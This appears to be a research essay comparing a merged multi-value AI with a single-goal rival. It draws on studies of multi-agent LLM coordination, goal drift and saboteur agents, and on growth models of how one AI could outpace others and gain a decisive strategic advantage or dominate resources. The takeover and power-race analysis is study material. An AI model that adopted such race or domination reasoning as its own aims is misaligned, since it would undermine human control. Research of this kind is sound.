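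A merged AI could prevent majority cycles by requiring every delegate to consent to any change. In the example with 100 units, the critical-level delegate would veto the search for cures and the reserve would stay intact. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, analyzed such systems in *Why Subagents?* (2019). For example, one member of a two-person committee might want pepperoni pizza while the other wants mushroom. If they have a pepperoni pizza, the first member vetoes a swap for mushroom, and if they have a mushroom pizza, the second vetoes the reverse. Nobody can drain their money by selling them a series of swaps, because one of them vetoes each swap.

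This committee has incomplete preferences, meaning that it ranks neither pizza above the other and keeps whichever it has. Wentworth showed that any set of preferences without cycles, over a finite number of options, is equivalent to a committee of this kind. So an agent can avoid being exploited without having a single utility function. Wentworth's main example is financial markets. Traders make only the trades that suit them, and the market's behavior depends on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on past trades. The behavior of a veto-based merged AI would also depend on its history. Two such AIs with the same delegates and options might act differently forever just because they started with different projects.

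The committee avoids bad trades, but it can also miss good ones. Wentworth came to accept this objection, and with David Lorell published a partial retraction, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In its example, John and David rate three of the available pizzas as follows:

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose chances to make each change come up equally often. If they give up both vetoes, John loses 1 point half the time and gains 2 points the other half, and so does David. Each gains half a point on average. If one chance comes up more often than the other, they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, with the odds set so that both still gain.

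Wentworth and Lorell argue that delegates will keep making such contracts until no more are available, and that the system will then behave as if it had a single utility function. If so, a pluralist merged AI has a reason to merge its values into one utility function even without rivals, because its delegates want the gains. The argument assumes that the delegates expect the same opportunities and that their bargaining doesn't break down. When delegates expect different opportunities, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might restore the gains, as in Critch's work.

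In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) disputes this conclusion. Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of deciding on each offer separately. It discards any plan that is worse than another by its own preferences, picks freely among the rest, and doesn't later switch to a plan it would have discarded. Picking a plan doesn't mean the agent prefers it to the others that remained. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains without having to rank every pair of options. The gaps in its preferences also don't gradually fill in until the preferences amount to a utility function. If no new options appear, the gaps don't fill in at all, and if new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how far they can fill in.

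Petersen's result suggests that delegates can keep their disagreements and still be coherent, but they have to evaluate long plans together, which is demanding. Newberry and Ord called settling every choice in advance hopelessly complex, and a system that plans only a few steps ahead will miss some of the gains. A merged AI with vetoes therefore has to plan more to be coherent, and will probably be slower to act.

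The delegates could also choose a rule between vetoes and fixed weights. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) extends Harsanyi's result to groups that can't rank every option, and gets a set of weighted sums instead of one. A merged AI could make a change only when every sum in its set favors it. In the example with the reserve, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 favor the simulation over the cures by 6.2 to 6.0, but weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 favor the cures by 6.4 to 5.2. An AI that allowed both sets of weights would not switch between the two projects, but it would still take the computing power out of reserve, because either project beats the reserve under both. The system gets stuck less often when the delegates can agree on a narrower range of weights.

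### Is a rival with one goal coherent?

Current AI models often contradict themselves even when they have only one goal, although the comparison so far has assumed that a fixed-objective rival would not. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a model runs a simulated startup for a year but can see only the last 20 turns, so it has to keep notes. Models that don't record which clients are hostile repeat the same costly mistakes. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a long simulation of running an online store, some models gradually stopped managing the store and following up on their own decisions. On a measure of whether activity continued throughout the run, human operators scored 100%, while the AI agents ranged from about 11% to 99%.

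Language models also struggle to keep a story consistent. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) tested six models on interactive narratives drawn from 100 films. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, but after 20 turns only 42% of its runs were still free of contradictions. Across all the models, 3.5% of runs lasted 100 turns without an explicit conflict. A contradiction in a story is a much smaller failure than abandoning a goal, so these figures probably overstate how often a model would lose track of its goal.

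Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested goals more directly. They told models to maximize profits in a stock-trading simulation, then sent them news and messages that pushed them toward cutting emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, however, several continued on its course, and some recognized the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively. In a related test, models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 stayed reliably on goal. A rival that hands work from older or weaker systems to newer ones could therefore carry old mistakes forward even if no one changed its objective.

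Another way to look for incoherence is to give a model the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this at least 30 times per question and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence." They found that it rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions in science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they were no better or slightly worse, though this trend was noisy.

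The measure is easy to misread. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), pointed out that a model can be almost always right and still score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and said the paper measured only whether errors were consistent across attempts. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the link between incoherence and longer reasoning may come from the questions, since a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one.

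Error-incoherence therefore isn't evidence that a model gives up resources to undo its own choices. It matters for a rival made of many copies, because copies that reach different answers to the same question may work against each other even if they all want the same thing. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. Suppose a model's squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.04, or 80% of its error. Averaging eight attempts would cut the variance to 0.005, or a third of the remaining error. But this takes eight times the computation, and the researchers note that it is often impractical for actions in the world, which can't be repeated from the same starting point. A fixed-objective rival may also need something like a committee, although its members would disagree only about how to reach the goal.

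These weaknesses are likely to shrink. Newer models have overtaken those used in all of these experiments, and Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task a model can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Better models would help both sides, because a pluralist merged AI's delegates would have the same lapses of memory and drift. The delegates might have one advantage, since each has a reason to object when the system drifts toward another's goals, whereas a copy that inherits a mistake may continue it. But some models in the trading simulation knew the right goal and still held on to the wrong stocks, so a delegate that notices the drift would also need the power to reverse it.

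## How much do today's AI systems lose when they must agree?

Researchers have measured how much performance language models lose by working in teams, and the losses range from almost nothing to everything. In nearly all of these experiments, the team members share a goal and differ only in knowledge or ability, whereas the delegates in a merged AI would also have different goals. The experiments therefore mostly measure losses from sharing and combining information. A fixed-objective rival made of many copies would have these losses too. A rival that could work as a single agent would avoid them, which would give it an advantage over the merged AI even if the delegates agreed about values.

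### Teams and single agents on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine language models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. Each model worked alone or in one of four kinds of team, which made 260 combinations in all:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
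- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralized team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has a central agent, but the others can also talk directly.

Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so a team that talked more had less left for the task. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response.

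| Structure | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | none |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

On average, the teams that communicated did about as well as a single agent but needed roughly four to six times as many turns.

The results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, centralized teams did 80.8% better than single agents, because one agent could follow regulatory news while others read company filings or studied operations. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% (hybrid) to 70% (independent). To build a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, one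 agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

The decentralized team most resembles a pluralist merged AI, because its members decide together as equals. It did 74.5% better than a single agent in finance, 5.4% worse in programming and 41.5% worse in Minecraft. A merged AI could avoid the worst of these losses by giving sequential tasks to one agent whenever the delegates agree on the aim.

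Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures created, not of how many more tasks the teams failed. By the paper's other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error amplification also did not by itself predict how well a team performed.

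Two other findings are worse for a pluralist system. Teams tended to help only when a single agent completed fewer than about 45% of the tasks, so the benefit may shrink as models improve. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. The researchers' formula predicts about 69 turns per task for a team of six and 157 for ten, although they fitted it to smaller teams. A merger of ten value systems that debated everything would be far slower than one of three.

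Most of these teams were copies of one model, whereas a merged AI would start from different models. In a small test on web research, centralized teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strongest model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher.

### When each agent has part of the information

The parties to a merger would bring different knowledge. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, isolated the cost of combining it. They took 32 kinds of puzzle that most models can solve alone and split each puzzle into two parts, neither of which was enough to find the answer. Two copies of a model received one part each and could exchange messages. The researchers defined the collaboration tax as

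tax = (one agent's average score with the whole puzzle) − (the pair's average score with a part each)

Dividing the tax by the single agent's score gives the share of performance lost. Across 11 models, the average loss was 28%. Pairs lost 44% on spatial tasks such as mazes, 24% on questions about relationships such as family trees, and 15% on constraint puzzles such as scheduling meetings.

The puzzles did not become much harder when they came in two parts. A single agent that received both parts separately scored nearly as well as one that received the whole puzzle, and at least 80% of the loss appeared only when two agents had to talk. Their conversations went wrong at four stages:

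1. **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither part of the puzzle supports. In one maze, an agent mixed up rows and columns and reported walls that did not exist, and the pair planned its route around them.
2. **Querying.** The agents don't ask for facts they lack. In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues, never asked each other a question, and got one answer out of twelve right.
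3. **Integration.** The agents commit to an answer before putting together what they both know.
4. **Re-derivation.** An agent accepts the answer without working through it again. In another maze, an agent drew a combined map, proposed a route through one of its walls, and ended the conversation in the same message.

About two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at more than one stage. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to name their sources, ask a specific question, write down their combined knowledge and redo the calculation, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss. Their conversations also became slightly shorter.

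More capable models lost less. The weakest lost about half their performance, while GPT-5 averaged 0.994 out of 1 alone and 0.932 when paired with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the loss on puzzles this simple is probably even smaller for today's leading models.

A weak partner still lowers a strong AI's performance. When GPT-5 worked with the much less capable GPT-4.1-nano, the pair scored between 0.71 and 0.76. This was far better than the 0.35 scored by two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, but well below the score of two copies of GPT-5. A strong AI that merged with a weak one and consulted it on everything could lose more in performance than it gained from the weak AI's resources.

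Larger groups have more trouble. In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for each of 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 agents, and every agent had to submit the correct answer to the whole task. They compared the teams with a single agent that had all the data. The table shows how far the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B teams fell below the single agent's, as a share of the single agent's rate.

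| Task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results, such as finding the largest number | 15% | 33% | 46% |
| Passing results to neighbors, such as running totals | 31% | 70% | 80% |
| Exchanging data among all agents, such as sorting a list | 49% | 85% | 100% |

The problems got larger as the number of agents increased, so the single agent struggled too. On the simplest tasks, its success rate fell from 97% with two agents' worth of data to 33% with fifty agents' worth, while the team of fifty succeeded 18% of the time.

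Liu and colleagues examined about 300 runs to find out why teams failed. In 37% of the runs, agents submitted answers before hearing from enough of the others. In 30% they didn't agree on one answer, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had several of these problems. In one run with 100 agents, 86 gave the same answer and the rest gave 11 different ones. A majority vote would have ended the disagreement, though not necessarily with the right answer.

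On the hardest tasks, teams did worse when one agent emerged as a leader, because it couldn't handle all the data the others sent. A rival with one goal could have the same problem if it sent every decision through a single center.

The number of agents in these experiments is also different from the number of value systems in a merger. A pluralist merged AI with three delegates might run thousands of copies, most of them doing work the delegates have already agreed on. If its rival ran just as many, both would suffer the losses that come with large teams. The pluralist system's additional loss would come from the few agents that had to settle what the others should do.

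### Compromise about facts

Language models often compromise when they should defer to whoever knows best. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below what they could have achieved by following the right member on every question.

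That standard is demanding because the right member changes from question to question. Compared with the best single model on each test, the teams scored 0.5 to 2 percentage points lower on four tests and 10.5 points lower on a mathematics test. When the researchers told the teams which member was most expert on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests.

Less capable models did much worse in an exercise that psychologists use with human teams. The agents had to rank 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent, the expert, received the information behind NASA's ranking. The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's, and 82% more when the other agents were told who the expert was. In one discussion, the expert explained that the heating unit should not move up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature,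 but another agent suggested moving it up to eighth place as a compromise.

In this exercise, teams that compromised more made larger errors, and teams that deferred more to the expert made smaller ones. Teams of eight also did worse than teams of two, because more uninformed opinions went into the result. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because they are trained to be agreeable, but they did not test this.

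A pluralist merged AI would have to keep questions of fact apart from questions of value. Splitting computing power among the three views makes sense, because each delegate gets part of what it wants. But averaging an expert's estimate of a machine's failure rate with an amateur's produces a worse estimate than the expert's alone. The delegates could leave such questions to whichever part of the system has the best record. They would have to trust its answer, though, and a delegate whose favorite project depended on that answer would have a reason to dispute it.

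### What a saboteur can do

The habit of compromising may also protect a team against sabotage. Pappu and colleagues gave one team member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, and the teams did almost as well as before. The researchers attribute this to discussion, which dilutes a saboteur's opinion just as it dilutes an expert's.

In another experiment, one saboteur was enough to prevent agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number and had no preference about the outcome. A group succeeded if two thirds of its members voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents held the same number, which had to be one that an honest agent had started with.

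Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of the runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the smaller one, Qwen3-8B, 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of sixteen 33.3%. When a single saboteur joined eight honest agents running the larger model, the success rate fell sharply. The saboteurs seldom tricked a group into a false agreement, and most failed runs ran out of time.

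The decision rules may explain why the two experiments came out differently. In the Moon exercise, the discussion ended after four rounds whatever happened, so a saboteur had to win over other agents to change the result. In the number game, a saboteur only had to keep the honest agents from agreeing. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so the rules may not be the whole explanation. But a merged AI that needs all its delegates to agree would face a similar danger, which is another reason to give them a deadline.

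Distrust made agreement harder even when it was unfounded. Groups of honest Qwen3-14B agents succeeded 75.4% of the time when their instructions did not mention saboteurs and 59.1% when the agents were warned that some might be present. The warned groups also took about twice as long to agree. Delegates in a merged AI would know that the others had different aims, so they might be similarly cautious.

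Some of this failure is avoidable. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that groups of language models can fail to agree even when fewer than a third of the members are faulty, although known algorithms are guaranteed to reach agreement under that condition. Delegates could run such an algorithm as ordinary software instead of relying on conversation. They would then all record the same decision, but they would still need a way to choose one when their goals differed.

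### How long agreement takes

When agents discuss a problem in rounds, the slowest one usually determines how long the discussion takes. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) timed three models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, as they compared and revised their answers.

| Questions | Rounds to agree | Fastest model, per round | Slowest model, per round |
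|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2.0 | 1.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds |
| General knowledge | 2.3 | 2.5 seconds | 45.0 seconds |
| Competition mathematics | 4.1 | 5.8 seconds | 370.6 seconds |

If every round waits for the slowest model, the models take about 25 minutes to agree on a competition problem, and the fastest model spends almost all of that time waiting. Removing one slow model would not solve this, because the slowest model changed from round to round. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in half the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%.

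The number of rounds was small by comparison. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) likewise found that agents deciding by consensus needed only one or two rounds on general knowledge questions. Agents that share a goal spend most of their time thinking within each round.

Ruan and colleagues reduced the delay by accepting an answer as soon as enough agents agreed on it and the agreement proved stable, then stopping the other agents. Their system was 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs. They required stability because a majority in one round can disappear in the next. In their example, two of three agents first answer 17, then one of the two corrects its mistake and the majority switches to 13, the correct answer.

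A merged AI could use this method for technical questions. For decisions about values, however, the method would let the two fastest of three delegates decide before the third had answered. A delegate on slower computers would lose influence for a reason unrelated to how many seats it held. The system could give each delegate a fixed time to respond, but then it would have to wait until the last one answered or the time ran out.

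Teams can also be faster than single models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of small models, each with 8 billion adjustable numbers in its network, with one model four times that size. Both could search the web and run code. The team averaged 7.9 seconds per question, compared with 32.9 seconds for the large model.

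The team was faster but at first less accurate, answering only 12.7% of a set of practical research questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for the large model. When the lead agent reasoned before assigning work, the team took just 0.6 seconds longer and got 23.0% right, the same as the large model when it was also allowed to reason. On competition mathematics, the team beat the large model 55% to 45%.

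The team was fast partly because its members didn't have to agree. The lead agent made the plan and kept short notes on progress, and the others carried out individual tasks without talking to one another. So dividing up work need not be slow, and a pluralist merged AI could use the same structure for anything its delegates had already settled, though a rival with one fixed goal could use it for everything.

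### When the agents' values differ

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested a situation closer to the one inside a merged AI. They took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. The models worked in pairs, and each chose one of five verdicts on who was to blame. If their verdicts differed, they read each other's explanations and tried again, for up to four rounds.

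| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Never agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 17.4% |

Between about a quarter and more than a third of the debates that began with a disagreement ended without agreement. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honesty, while the other two models emphasized empathetic dialogue more.

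GPT-4.1 usually prevailed in its debates with Claude and Gemini. It changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini, whereas Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of debates with GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 41.2%. This resembles the advantage an obstinate party has in bargaining theory, though nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 was holding out on purpose. When the models spoke in turn instead of simultaneously, GPT-4.1 conformed much more readily, and the speaking order strongly affected its verdicts. In a merged AI, such procedural details could matter as much as the number of seats.

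When two models began a debate in disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they failed to agree. The models seem to have adopted each other's reasons instead of keeping their own and striking a deal. This would be worrying in a parliament if delegates did it because they were agreeable, since the system would gradually lose the variety it was built to preserve. If good arguments persuaded them, it would be the kind of moral learning that a pluralist system is supposed to allow.

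Group discussion can also push moral judgments in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compared models that judged moral dilemmas alone with groups of two or three that discussed them for six rounds. The groups were more willing to put overall welfare ahead of moral duties. If delegates had a similar tendency, discussion would favor some of them however the seats were distributed.

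These studies differ from a negotiation in a merged AI. Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement. The models gained nothing by winning and could not concede one dilemma in exchange for winning another. Such trades might have ended some of the deadlocks, though having something to gain or lose might have created others.

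The experiments allow a rough estimate of a merged AI's negotiation share, the fraction of its working time spent waiting for its delegates to agree. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent needed 7.2 turns per task and a team that debated as equals needed 26.1. If every turn takes the same time and all 18.9 extra turns are negotiation, a system that debated every task would have a negotiation share of 18.9/26.1, or 72%. If it debated one task in twenty and gave the rest to single agents, the average task would take 8.1 turns and the share would fall to 12%. If it debated one task in a hundred, the share would be under 3%.

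Agents that work in parallel would take less time than the number of turns implies, but delegates with conflicting values might need many more turns. Halving the number of decisions that need everyone's agreement would cut the share of time spent reaching agreement as much as halving the time each agreement takes.

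## How large a cost would lose the contest?

Whether a negotiation share of 3% or 72% would do serious damage depends on how much the contestants grow before the contest ends. A simple growth model can illustrate this, though its numbers are chosen for convenience and are not a forecast.

Suppose the fixed-objective rival grows at a steady rate g. The pluralist merged AI would grow just as fast if its delegates agreed instantly, but it spends a fraction c of its time waiting for them, so it grows at (1 − c)g. When the rival has doubled n times, the pluralist AI has doubled only (1 − c)n times. Its size relative to the rival's has changed by a factor of

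2^(−cn)

Size here means the resources the two AIs need to compete, such as computing power and factories. If they start out the same size, the pluralist AI ends up with the following share of its rival's size.

| Negotiation share | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 93% | 87% |
| 5% | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 72% | 8% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

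Twenty doublings make the rival about a million times its starting size. Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). At that pace, 20 doublings would take about 600 years. AI hardware grows much faster, with the computing capacity added each quarter doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the contestants grew that fast, 20 doublings would take 15 years, and a two-year contest would have fewer than three. After those two years, a pluralist AI with a negotiation share of 5% would be 91% of its rival's size, and one with a share of 20% would be 69%.

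A fixed delay, by contrast, leaves the pluralist AI at a constant fraction of its rival's size. Suppose the delegates deadlock for one week and agree instantly ever after. The pluralist AI then follows the same growth path as its rival, one week late. If the lag is L and both AIs double in size in time d, the pluralist AI is 2^(−L/d) times the size of its rival. A one-week lag makes it about 1% smaller than its rival when doubling takes a year, 15% smaller when it takes a month, and half the size when it takes a week.

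The lag stays the same length, but it leaves the AI proportionally further behind its rival if growth speeds up. An AI that loses a week when doubling takes a year is still a week behind when doubling takes a week, and it is then half its rival's size. Settling disagreements early, while growth is slow, therefore doesn't prevent this disadvantage unless the AI can make up the lost time.

### The advantage of starting larger

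A merger pools the resources of several AIs, so it may begin well ahead. If it starts s times as large as its rival and its negotiation share is c, the rival needs log₂(s)/c doublings to overtake it. A merger that starts twice as large stays ahead for 100 doublings if its negotiation share is 1%, 20 if it is 5%, and only five if it is 20%.

Better methods would help the merged AI more than extra size, because they affect its growth rate. If the partners' combined knowledge raised that rate by 5.3%, the increase would offset a negotiation share of 5% for as long as the contest lasted. In the model, c is only the amount by which the merged AI's coordination losses exceed its rival's.

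Each new partner of equal size enlarges the merger by a smaller percentage than the one before. The second doubles its size, while the tenth adds only 11%. If each raised the negotiation share by one percentage point, the tenth partner's contribution would be gone after 15 doublings and the second's after 100. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to teams of language models suggests that later partners would also add more negotiating time. A merger of a few large AIs is therefore in a better position than one of many small AIs with the same total resources.

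### If growth accelerates

Steady growth is the assumption that matters most. Forethought describes how it might fail after the arrival of AGI. Output could pay for more AI labor, which would produce more output, so an economy's growth rate would rise with its size. The essay illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k sets the speed. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size. The equation predicts infinite output at a finite date, so it can hold only until growth runs into physical limits.

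Applying the negotiation share to this equation gives a much harsher result. The pluralist AI and its rival start at the same size, and the table compares their sizes after the rival has doubled ten times.

| Negotiation share | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 9% |
| 5% | 71% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 0.5% |

When growth accelerates, an AI that falls slightly behind also grows more slowly because it is smaller, so even a small negotiation share can lead to defeat. But the same feedback helps a merger that starts out larger. A merger that starts s times as large as its rival, with a negotiation share of c, initially grows s(1 − c) times as fast, and it pulls away if this is more than 1. A merger twice its rival's size would win with any negotiation share below 50%, and one that was 6% larger would win with a share of 5%.

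*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which any lead can only widen once AI systems do all AI research, because the best system then sets the pace of its own improvement. Forethought finds accelerating growth plausible but notes that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration from AGI. Progress in AI so far has required rapidly rising spending, which suggests diminishing returns. If returns diminish fast enough, the larger AI slows down first and the pluralist AI catches up.

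Trade would also weaken the feedback, because AIs that trade extensively grow as one economy. In Forethought's example, the United States has 25% of world output and stops trading with everyone else. The other countries, with 75%, form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to stop trading with the rest without being outgrown. Likewise, a fixed-objective rival would need to be larger than the pluralist AI and all its trading partners combined. Smaller AIs that saw it pulling ahead would have reason to ally against it, although the allies would have to negotiate too.

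### If the slower AI can copy

The growth model also assumes that neither AI learns from the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. In the paper's example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The example's inputs come from a scenario, not from measurements.

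Adding copying to the growth model limits how far a pluralist AI can fall behind. Suppose its negotiation share is 20%, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month, with the gap measured in doublings. The gap widens until copying offsets the growth lost to negotiation. The pluralist AI then levels off at 89% of the rival's size if the rival doubles every year, and at 25% if the rival doubles every month. So copying largely removes the danger when growth is slow, but not when it is fast. Copying also spreads only knowledge, so an AI that lacks hardware would still have to build it.

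A pluralist AI that starts ahead can slow down more without losing. Gan finds that a leader stays ahead as long as it advances faster than the follower could through its own research alone. With the example's parameters, a leader could lose about 87% of its pace and stay ahead, because the follower does so little research of its own. But a follower that was just as good at research would overtake any leader with a growth penalty, unless the leader finished first. Assuming that the two sides are equally good at research can therefore also reverse the result.

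There is some evidence that copying works. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, but did not gain a durable lead in capability. More recent figures are similar. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Yet in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By Epoch AI's figures, an American model had passed that level about four months earlier, in March.

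A single AI might not leak its technology the way human companies do, however. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* treats copying as the strongest objection to its argument, because a leader could prevent it only with a large, well-coordinated effort. American firms compete to sell their technology abroad, and OpenAI made systems like o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing o1. A rival AI with one fixed goal wouldn't contain competing firms. A commenter on the paper argued that spying and leaks would mostly stop once AIs replaced the human staff, since no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

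Theft might continue anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if well-resourced attackers can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up its neural network), competitors can catch up without repeating the research. They would still need the skill to use and improve what they stole.

### When a lead becomes decisive

The merged AI can fall behind a rival without losing. The rival wins outright if it gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough for it to dominate the world.

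An AI can turn a small head start into such a lead by improving itself only if it doubles its capability in much less time than its competitors need to reach its current level. The fixed-delay formula shows why, since with a four-month lead the leader's advantage depends on the doubling time as follows:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 times |
| Four months | 2 times |
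| One month | 16 times |
| One week | about 170,000 times |

Four months of progress is a realistic lead for one of today's top developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points are worth a little over four months of progress. But Fable 5.2 held the lead alone for no more than ten days. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched its score by November 19. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which is about seven months behind Fable 5.2 on the same trend.

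Long leads have been rare. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for much more than three months. These leads are measured by benchmark scores, mostly of released models, and a high score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) tested both leaders on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met its standard for an employee.

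If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer four months ahead completes about one round of improvement before a competitor reaches the leader's starting point. One round is unlikely to be enough to win. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if progress is continuous, no single step in capability gives a decisive advantage, and a leader might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15. At today's pace, a few days of negotiation per training run would probably not decide a contest, but they would matter a great deal if doubling took a week.

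How much the negotiation share matters depends on what makes a lead decisive. Suppose the rival has to become ten times as large as the pluralist AI. If the two start equal and grow steadily, the rival needs 17 doublings with a negotiation share of 20%, 66 with a share of 5%, and 332 with a share of 1%. It could reach the limits of available resources first. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Growing from using all the sunlight that falls on Earth to using the Sun's entire output would take only about 30 doublings.

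A small delay matters more in a race to a milestone, such as a weapon with no known defense or the first self-replicating factories in space. Suppose the milestone is ten doublings away and each doubling takes a month. A rival that starts level with the pluralist AI gets there in 10 months. With a negotiation share of 5%, the pluralist AI arrives 16 days later and loses if the first to arrive can shut out the second. If it had reached the starting level four months before the rival, it would win with any share below about 29%.

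It is unclear whether such milestones exist. Forethought treats the solar system's resources as a possible case but is unsure whether an actor with 60% of the world's output could seize over 90% of them. If the resources were divided in proportion to economic strength, an actor that arrived slightly late would lose very little.

### Attack and defense

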